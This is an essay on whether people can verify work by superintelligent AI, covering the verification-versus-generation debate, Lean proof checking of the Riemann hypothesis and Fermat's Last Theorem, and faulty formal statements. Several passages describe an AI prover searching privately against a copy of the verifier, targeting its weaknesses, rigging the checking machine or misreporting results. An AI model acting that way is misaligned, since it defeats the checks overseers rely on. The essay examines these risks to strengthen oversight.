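Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI before Leike took over the team, makes a similar argument from experience. He argues that even a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognize an important new idea without being able to produce one. Confirming that somebody has built a good quantum computer is much easier than building it, as long as you can run experiments on it.

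In other everyday cases, checking is as hard as finding, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, according to Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as with a teacher's answer key or a programmer's thorough set of tests. But somebody has to produce the answer key first, and nobody has one for a problem that a superintelligence is the first to solve.

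One of Wei's examples of an easy check can miss important problems. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any user can quickly see whether it works, in the sense that the pages load and the buttons respond. But normal use may never reveal whether the site leaks private messages.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the argument from NP is close to circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easy elsewhere. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy because it can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes.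 Deciding whether it halts means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number.

Christiano replies that a verifier only has to judge the program it is given. Someone who asked for a program that halts and received the Goldbach program could reject it and ask for a simpler one. This answers the counterexample, because Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs but does not make any particular useful program hard to check. However, rejecting whatever one cannot follow protects soundness by giving up completeness, so people would also reject correct work that was too difficult for them, possibly including the work they most needed.

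The policy also depends on people noticing when they have failed to follow something. Suppose a program starts at 1, repeatedly subtracts 0.1 and stops when it reaches exactly 0. On an ordinary computer it runs forever, although it looks certain to stop after ten steps. Standard computer arithmetic stores 0.1 only approximately, so the result after ten steps is slightly above 0, and the next subtraction takes it below. A reviewer who didn't know this would approve the program with confidence, but could confirm the fault within minutes once somebody explained the rounding error.

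This example could support both Wentworth's argument and Christiano's. Wentworth argues that verification becomes hard when an adversary looks for cases that will fool the verifier, or when a claim has to hold for every input. On this view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano accepts that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to examine everything. But he proposes that other AI systems search for the flaw, since people can easily confirm a correct report, for example by running the attack to see whether it works.

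Christiano asks for an example of a software flaw that people would struggle to confirm even after somebody had pointed it out. Wentworth answers that people would rarely notice such flaws, so the lack of known examples proves little. Wentworth adds that juries often reach wrong verdicts even though lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases. In response, Christiano cites a contest for programs that look innocent but contain a hidden malicious function. In the entries Christiano examined, a layperson could recognize the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Christiano also suggests looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. This seems the better way to settle the matter, because the hours needed would show how quickly verification gets harder.

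Christiano's evidence is strongest for claims that a fault exists, which have the same form as an NP question with the answer yes. But before people use a program in a power station, they want to know that no input will trigger a dangerous fault. If the AI systems searching for faults find none, people still have to judge how thorough and honest the search was.

There is also a theoretical argument that verification can never be harder than solving, because a verifier could ignore the prover's evidence, solve the problem independently and compare the answers. This works when the verifier can carry out the prover's method, but people cannot if it requires a superintelligence.

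Even if Leike and Christiano are right that judging work is generally easier than producing it, the people overseeing an AI may lack the time or skill to judge its work. If an expert would need a thousand years to design something and a hundredth of that time to check it, checking would still take ten years. Leike similarly argues that improvements in AI do not raise the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate.

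### Searching for an answer that passes

Leike's and Christiano's examples mostly involve judging one piece of work at a time. An AI system can produce thousands of candidates and keep whichever one passes. Suppose each wrong answer independently has a 1% chance of getting past the verifier. The chance that the verifier rejects n wrong answers in a row is then 0.99ⁿ. For any false acceptance rate a,

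chance that at least one wrong answer passes = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a false acceptance rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false acceptance reaches one half after 69 attempts and 99.3% after 500. Keeping that chance below 1% over 500 attempts would require a rate of about one in 50,000.

Most of the answers a verifier accepts can be wrong even if the system isn't dishonest. If a system produces 500 wrong answers for each right one, and the verifier accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones, it accepts on average five wrong answers for each right one. Systems usually produce more wrong answers for each right one on harder problems, so the same verifier's approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. Wei argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks where checking is easy, because developers can reward the answers that pass. If the check has faults, training also rewards answers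 that exploit them.

A prover needs fewer attempts if it can target the verifier's weaknesses. If each wrong answer has a 1% chance of passing, the prover must submit 459 to have a 99% chance that at least one passes. If targeting raises the chance for each answer to 20%, it must submit 21. If the verifier checks only the last digit of a product, a single wrong answer with the correct last digit will pass.

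Repeated attempts also give people more chances to catch the prover. Christiano argues that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful. A verifier that detects only 30% of sabotage attempts has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts. If people respond to a rejection by simply asking for another answer, the prover will eventually get a bad one through. If they investigate and stop using a system that has tried to deceive them, even a mediocre verifier can limit the damage, unless a single success would be disastrous, since the first attempt still has a 70% chance of getting through.

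A prover may also be able to search in private. If it has a copy of the verifier, or can predict the verifier's judgements well, it can test hundreds of wrong answers and submit only one that passes. People would then see a single submission and no rejections. Private search doesn't help against a full multiplication, which has a false acceptance rate of zero. No wrong factors of RSA-896 would pass, however many the prover tried, even if it knew exactly how the verifier worked.

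## How a small program checks a very long proof

A reader can check a claimed factorization of a number by multiplying the two factors. Formal proofs make theorems checkable in a similar way, because they spell out every step in a fixed logical language.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write and check formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft, and mathematicians now use it more than any other proof assistant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Lean's library, Mathlib. A new proof can cite any of them, so its author does not have to start from the axioms.

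### What the kernel does

Lean's kernel contains the rules of its logic, and a theorem counts as proved only if the kernel accepts its proof. Every other part of the system can only propose proofs. This includes the AI models that write Lean code and the small search programs, called tactics, that fill in routine steps. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist Robin Milner, who about half a century ago confined the rules of inference to a protected part of a program, so that no other part could create a theorem. Lean also records each finished proof in full, so other programs can check it again.

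A very small proof shows what the kernel does. Let p and q be any two statements, and let the theorem be that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. In Lean, the whole proof is:

fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩

Here hp stands for a proof of p, and hq for a proof of q. The line is a recipe that takes the two proofs as a pair and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel checks it as follows:

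1. It assumes a proof of "p and q".
2. One rule says that a proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A followed by a proof of B. So hp proves p, and hq proves q.
3. By the same rule, a proof of A followed by a proof of B makes a proof of "A and B". The recipe returns hq and then hp, which makes a proof of "q and p".
4. Another rule says that a recipe for turning a proof of A into a proof of B is itself a proof of "if A, then B". So the line proves "if p and q, then q and p".
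5. The kernel compares this with the theorem as stated. The two match, so it accepts the proof.

If the author had written ⟨hp, hq⟩ on the right, step 3 would have produced "p and q" and the kernel would have rejected the proof. A human reader might forgive the slip because the two statements are plainly equivalent, but the kernel does not accept one in place of the other.

The kernel can also calculate. LambdaClass's *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2, whose proof is one word, "rfl". The kernel computes both sides, checks that they are identical and accepts the proof.

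The kernel can do this without understanding what a theorem means or how its author thought of it. It applies the same rules to a student's homework as to a superintelligence's discovery, and rejects any proof with a missing step, however clever the rest is. Submitting many wrong proofs doesn't help either, because a kernel without bugs never accepts one, just as doing a multiplication in full never confirms a wrong answer.

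The time needed to check a proof depends on how many steps it has and how much calculation they require, not on the gap in ability between the prover and the people running the kernel. The prover bears the burden of writing out every step.

### Four questions about a checked proof

When the kernel accepts a proof, people know that a formal statement is a theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean cannot establish whether that statement is the one its author intended. The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, written to mislead the user or exploit faults in the system. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for them. One reason for caution is that Lean code can run commands on the computer that compiles it.

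Kevin Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena. On 12 November 2026, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Buzzard set out four questions to ask when somebody says that Lean has checked an AI-generated proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language? Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to judge this.
2. Does the code compile? Compiling runs the tactics, produces the complete proofs and passes them to the kernel.
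3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? It might prove something else under the same name.
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet run all these tests on many of the proofs that OpenAI released in October. The release had 722 mathematics papers, and about 45% of them came with Lean code.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. In the announcement, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted having little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. A written version had run to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. No referee could have checked it, so trust in the proof depended on the Lean code.

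The first question was easier to answer because Alpöge's code uses a formal statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Nobody had to judge a statement that the prover had written for itself. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number s (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. In Mathlib's version, if the function equals zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Mathematicians already knew that the negative even numbers were zeros, and the function has no finite value at 1.

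Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors and obtained identical copies of the resulting proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished compiling it on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the code, compiled.

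Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms the proof depends on. The kernel accepts axioms, like the megatheorems in DeepMind's collection, without proof, so a dishonest author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom. Alpöge's proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it merge objects that count as equivalent into one.

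The third question was whether the code proved the intended theorem. Code could, for example, redefine the zeta function so that a theorem named after Riemann became trivial. The volunteers therefore wrote a separate file stating the intended theorem using only Mathlib. Two independent tools, a program called comparator and a feature of a proof checker called con-leche, compared this statement with the one that Alpöge's code proves, and both found that they were the same.

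For the fourth question, the volunteers used an inert export of the proof, a plain list of its declarations (definitions and theorems, with their proofs) that contains no commands a computer could run. Malicious code in the original files therefore could not interfere with the check. The volunteers ran the list through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in all the others. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent.

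An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the whole export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 parallel threads. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda's run adds up to about 37 hours of single-thread work, or less than a tenth of a second per declaration.

Even very rare random mistakes would add up over a proof this long, as they do over a chain of papers. If each declaration had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that the checker missed, the whole proof would have a 77% chance of containing at least one. A kernel avoids this because it applies exact rules at every step.

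Sutherland's results also help test the claim that checking time does not depend on how hard the mathematics is. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Riemann proof took a little more than twice as much thread time per line of code. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different computers, but a factor of two is far smaller than the difference in difficulty between a typical library theorem and a problem that had been open since 1859.

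Some kernels did not accept the proof at first. The versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, that came with Lean could not check it because they did not support one kind of definition the proof uses. A kernel called lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules with long calculations, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. These failures of completeness took up some of the volunteers' time but could not have let a false theorem through.

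On 21 November, one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. They certified that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and its proof were both correct. They did not claim to understand the argument, and said they looked forward to the work of explaining its new ideas.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes another attempt on the same problem, made public on the day of Alpöge's release. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft, found with the help of AI models. Experts then had to assess those reports, whereas the kernels had produced a definite result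 on a far longer proof within a day.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI coding tool from the same company as the prover. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo ran with the same tool, which also found no errors. If the tool had misreported the results, neither check would have been worth much by itself. But Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands for checking it, and Rubinstein published the scripts, so anyone can repeat the work without AI.

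### Proofs too large for ordinary computers

The kernels needed little time to check Alpöge's proof, but a lot of memory. Sutherland's export is 61.6 gigabytes (GB), and rechecking it with comparator requires roughly 100 GB of memory, several times what most laptops have. Buzzard had the same problem earlier in the year with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

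In August 2026, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days translating a version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the translation contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Hales reports that an earlier formal proof, of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. At that pace, 13 million lines would have taken about 520 work-years. People used to write formal proofs so slowly that checking them was rarely the bottleneck, but AI systems can now produce proofs faster than many people's computers can check them.

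Anthropic asked Buzzard, who was leading a project to formalize the same theorem, to look at the code. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer, but the machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Buzzard reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the code compiled there, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, and passed the comparator check.

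This meant that the prover had supplied the computer the verifier used to check its work. A dishonest prover could rig such a machine to report success. This mattered little here, because Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. For a new theorem, verifiers need machines that the prover does not control, such as the university servers that Rubinstein used for the Riemann proof.

Lean projects are still growing. De Moura mentions one with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to this size. If checking time, export size and memory use grow in proportion to the number of lines, Nanoda would need about 27 hours to check a billion lines on the computer Sutherland used, which is tolerable. But the export would fill about 3.6 terabytes, and rechecking it with comparator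 would take almost six terabytes of memory. De Moura's team is working on more compact exports and on incremental checking, which avoids rechecking the whole library after every addition.

A prover can also reduce the work of checking by finding a shorter proof. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) describes how volunteers tried to trim Alpöge's code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use. They could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

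Rubinstein compiled the short version and ran comparator on it. The theorem statements were identical to those in the original, and six kernels accepted the new proofs in a five-hour run. The kernels checked the new argument from the axioms up, so nobody had to compare it with the old one. According to Jay, compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. With Mathlib already compiled, the short version takes one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory, comparable to a good home computer.

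## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel can only compare one formal object with another. Mathematicians pose their problems in ordinary language, so people have to judge whether a formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Mathlib already has a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but most new theorems don't have one.

### Mistakes in short statements

Buzzard gives an example on Xena of how a statement can go wrong. Two lines of Lean define something named FermatsLastTheorem, and the second line amounts to this:

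∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, and Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, start at 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the definition because it checks only that the statement is well formed, not that it is true.

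Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would soon look for the reason. Other errors make a statement easier to prove, and a successful proof can then hide them. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof quickly proved an inequality for a formalization project. The inequality was supposed to contain the term n^(3/2). According to the mathematician Terence Tao, in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026), Lean treated 3 and 2 as natural numbers, whose division drops the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became n. An AI tool had drafted the statement, and Tao thought he had probably not reviewed it carefully enough, because it compiled and "looked" right. He adds that a person proving it might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy.

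Tao considers such slips self-correcting as long as the final theorem is stated correctly. The wrong inequality would have been useless when somebody tried to apply it later in the project. Verifiers therefore need to read only the final statement and every definition it uses, not the thousands of intermediate statements in a long formal proof.

A discussion on the Lean community's forum, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), describes a case where the final statement was wrong. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the famous open problem was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Forum members Tomas Skrivan and Mirek Olšák examined a mostly AI-generated Lean version of the problem. It required a permanent smooth flow to have an infinite duration, but it also required every duration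 to be a finite number, so no flow could qualify. It also allowed a flow to occupy an empty region of space, where it satisfied every equation because there were no points to check. Any flow could then be replaced by an empty one that lasted longer, so no flow could count as breaking down.

Olšák ruled out both outcomes in a few lines each and jokingly posted a complete solution to the million-dollar problem. A smooth flow must either last or break down, so refuting both showed that the formal statement was faulty. Another member, Jason Rute, expected the community to scrutinize any claimed Lean proof of a Millennium problem, and worried more about "little theorems" that don't attract that attention. A superintelligence could produce far more of those than people would have time to read.

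### Testing a statement

Google DeepMind maintains a collection of problems stated in Lean, separate from its Formal Papers. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Conjectures* that it contains 2,615 statements, 1,029 of them open research conjectures. Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review every contribution. Even so, contributors had fixed 291 faulty statements, about one for every nine in the collection, and nobody knows how many remain.

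Most of the faults arose in translation, but some came from the original problems. Paul Erdős asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many of the values f(n) are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed extra conditions. For instance, if the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. The website that catalogues Erdős's problems now includes the conditions.

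Two kinds of test supplement human reading of the collection. Contributors prove simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. These checks and other basic facts about the definitions make up almost a quarter of the statements. AlphaProof and other systems also regularly try to prove and disprove everything in the collection. When people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements, so a proof of an open conjecture is a reason to reread its formal statement. A disproof attempt would have immediately exposed the error in the two-line version of Fermat's theorem.

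A proof can remain valid after the formal statement is corrected. The Lean version of another Erdős problem, number 124, contained an unintended extra assumption, which made it weaker than the real problem. An AI system called Aristotle proved it without using the assumption, so its proof worked for the real problem too. These tests are best at catching formal statements that are false or far too easy. A statement that is true, difficult and slightly different from the intended one could pass them all.

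### When the definitions are long

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a person who knows to exclude zero can check it in a minute, even though the formal proof has 13 million lines. How much people must check depends on how many new definitions the statement needs. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to define the problem.

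The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. If an expert could check 100 lines an hour, the 5,600 lines would take 56 hours, close to the 50 hours that some referees have spent on a single paper.

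Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof of the statement is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definitions left out one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false and the kernel would reject every proof. But if they included groups that don't belong on the list, every finite simple group would still be on it. The code would then prove a weaker theorem than the one mathematicians know, and only somebody who read the definitions would find out.

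Definitions are also hard to check because mathematicians often use one name or symbol for several things. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six formal objects that a single integral sign could stand for. Chow (2025), in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, gives the example of the Fourier transform, whose definition varies by constant factors between authors. A formula that is correct under one convention can be false under another.

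### OpenAI's October manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. A sign error led to the withdrawals, and none of the three manuscripts came with Lean code.

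Having Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in its own right.

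OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It had said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalizations were unfinished. The 38 main theorems may all be correct, but the evidence for each is a prose argument that someone still has to read, as with the papers that have no code. Readers cannot tell from a label such as "checked in Lean" whether the code proves a paper's main theorem, though a Lean expert can usually find out by comparing the statement in the paper with the one in the code.

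### A proved theorem with an unchecked prose proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean code may prove it by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but p(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, even though the argument ChatGPT had been given was wrong.

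If an AI system has to produce code that compiles and a step in the paper fails, it can succeed only by replacing that step. The system is therefore useful for establishing theorems but unreliable as a referee unless it also reports what it changed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with a Lean formalization. The long paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes a fluid that starts at rest and whose speed, under a smooth outside force, grows without limit in a finite time. One lemma in the paper estimates the size of a function using four more derivatives of its source than the result has. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean version of another estimate, for a pressure term, depends on an additional quantity and has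 a substantially different proof.

The mismatch over derivatives probably comes from a looser calculation in Lean, not from a mistake in the paper. The paper splits the function into waves and adds up their sizes. Four extra derivatives make the terms shrink like 1/k⁴ as the frequency k grows, and one step of the argument multiplies them by k, leaving 1/k³. The sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof leaves 1/k⁴, which shrinks faster than the proof needs. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order.

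Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They conclude that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, because its lemmas and intermediate arguments could contain errors that the Lean proof avoids. Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency to Compositionality*, sums up the dispute as "compilation certifies composition, not correspondence." Lean has confirmed that the pieces of the formal proof fit together, but not that they match the paper.

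Once people have checked its statement, the formal proof is enough for a reader who wants to know whether the equations can break down, but a faulty lemma could waste months of work for someone who wants to reuse the paper's methods on another equation. Both need to know exactly what was proved. OpenAI proved versions C and D of the official problem, which allow an outside force, and a reader who hears only that "fluids can blow up" could easily think the result covers a fluid with no outside force.

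### How far an impossibility theorem applies

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary language is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook whose author picks an equation containing a number n and several unknowns, and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

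The remark is elementary algebra if N exists, but N may not exist. If the equation is x + y − n = 0, then x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark, but a careless one might use Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean would then take N to be 0 and r to be 1, and accept the algebra.

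To avoid this mistake for every equation, a translator would have to decide in each case whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, no program can always do so, even with an oracle that determines which programs halt. They then construct a series of increasingly hard versions of the example, in which an oracle for the easier versions is never enough for the harder ones. A translator that had to handle every version would face a problem harder than any one of them, which is what they mean by "any computational problem".

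The theorem applies to a translator that must always either translate faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation is possible. It doesn't apply to a translator that may also answer "I can't tell", though such a translator will leave some cases unsettled. It could ask the author to prove that N exists, as a good referee would, or translate the remark with "if N exists" in front. The theorem would also apply to a human translator who could do no more than a computer can, yet people state theorems precisely every day by choosing objects that they can show to exist. The result doesn't make it hard to see that the two-line version of Fermat's theorem should exclude zero.

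Actual translations give better evidence for concern. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote forum members who examined the results. For one book, Meta reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements, but one of those members, Jack McCarthy, could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems. Evidently an AI reviewer, like a hurried human one, can miss serious errors in Lean code that reads well and compiles.

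When the original statement is already formal, a translation can be proved faithful to it. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, announced Lean translations of 1,276 theorem statements from a textbook written for Rocq, another proof assistant. The release includes formal proofs that the translations match the originals. People therefore have to judge a statement's meaning only once, when somebody first translates it from ordinary language into a formal one.

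### Specifications for software and AI

Programmers can also prove that a program meets its specification, which is the formal statement of what the program should do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, which is obvious once pointed out.

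A proof about a program that acts in the physical world also needs a model of that world. Suppose engineers prove that an automatic brake always stops a car travelling at 20 metres per second within 30 metres, assuming that the brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres, so the proof is correct. But on a wet road that halves the braking force, the assumption is false and the car needs 50 metres.

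*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this approach to advanced AI through a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. People could then check the proof mechanically, as they do in mathematics, without understanding how the AI system reasons.

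Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, present a narrower version called proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a rule that a computer can check, and an AI system must return each answer with a proof that the answer follows the rule. Before acting on an answer, the user runs an independent checker and records a commitment to the answer and its proof in a permanent log. The working examples include a tax calculation and an autonomous vehicle's compliance with its rules. For tax, following the rule is close to what people want, because the law already defines the correct amount in some detail. Avni and colleagues exclude from their framework whether the rule is right and whether the inputs are genuine, so a valid proof based on a false income would still give the wrong tax.

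The main objection to broader proposals is that nobody can yet write "harms nobody" as a formal statement. Suppose a hospital wants a proof that an AI system's treatment plans are harmless. If harm means any injury, the system can never recommend surgery. If it means leaving patients worse off than they would have been without the treatment, the specification needs a model of that outcome, which nobody can observe. Requiring certainty would rule out every drug with a rare side effect, so the specification must also set an acceptable level of risk, and the world model must estimate each patient's risk correctly.

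Supporters can reply that a useful specification does not have to cover every harm. A rule that a pump must never deliver more than 5 milligrams of a drug in an hour is easy to read, and a proof that the pump's software obeys it would prevent some deaths, but it would not prevent the pump from delivering the wrong drug. Engineers can add a rule for that and for each other danger they think of. This works well for a pump, which can do only a few things. A superintelligence would have many more options, and if it were searching for plans that satisfy the rules, it could find harmful ones that nobody had thought to forbid.

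*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code, and that this matters to anyone who hopes to build a superintelligence on formal reasoning. An AI system could draft the specification and the world model, but people would then have to judge whether the draft said what they meant. Experts have not yet done this for 5,600 lines about finite groups, even though every term in them has an exact definition. A model of how medicines affect people would probably be much longer, and people would also have to know whether it was true.

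## Who checks the checker

Even when a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, trust in the theorem depends on the program that checked its proof, and that program could have a bug. A second program could check the first, but then people would need a reason to trust the second.

### The regress argument

Yampolskiy argues from this problem that nothing can be fully verified. He quotes Cristian Calude and colleagues, who observe that whoever checks a proof, human or computer, can make a mistake. Someone has to check the checker, then someone else has to check that check, and eventually "one runs out of agents". He also quotes Donald MacKenzie, a historian of computer proof, who asked whether a strict notion of proof would require formally verifying the proving software too. MacKenzie compared this to the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards. Yampolskiy adds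 that the chain typically ends with a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify with current technology.

No proof therefore comes with an absolute guarantee, but people can still be very confident in one if several checkers approve it, even when none of them is very reliable alone. Suppose a proof has a 10% chance of being wrong, and three people check it who never reject a correct proof but each miss a wrong one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and all three approve, the chance that the proof is wrong falls to about one in 9,000. If three more checkers like them also approve, it falls to about one in nine million.

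Yampolskiy accepts this. He expects probabilistic methods to give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and says his own paper is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is".

He also quotes a stronger claim from 1972, by the mathematician Philip Davis, that people and machines make mistakes in checking proofs at rates of "roughly the same order of magnitude". The evidence since then does not support this, although the records for people and machines measure different things. Bergman found serious errors in a third of the published papers he reviewed. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's system of a kernel backed by separate checkers worked for many years with very few bugs that could let a false theorem through.

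Yampolskiy extends the regress to AI, arguing that an AI system can serve as a verifier and therefore cannot be fully verified itself. This shows only that certainty is impossible. The regress applies equally to a pocket calculator, so people cannot use it to decide how much to trust a kernel or a superintelligence. To decide that, they need to know what faults each has had and how hard those faults were to exploit.

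### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

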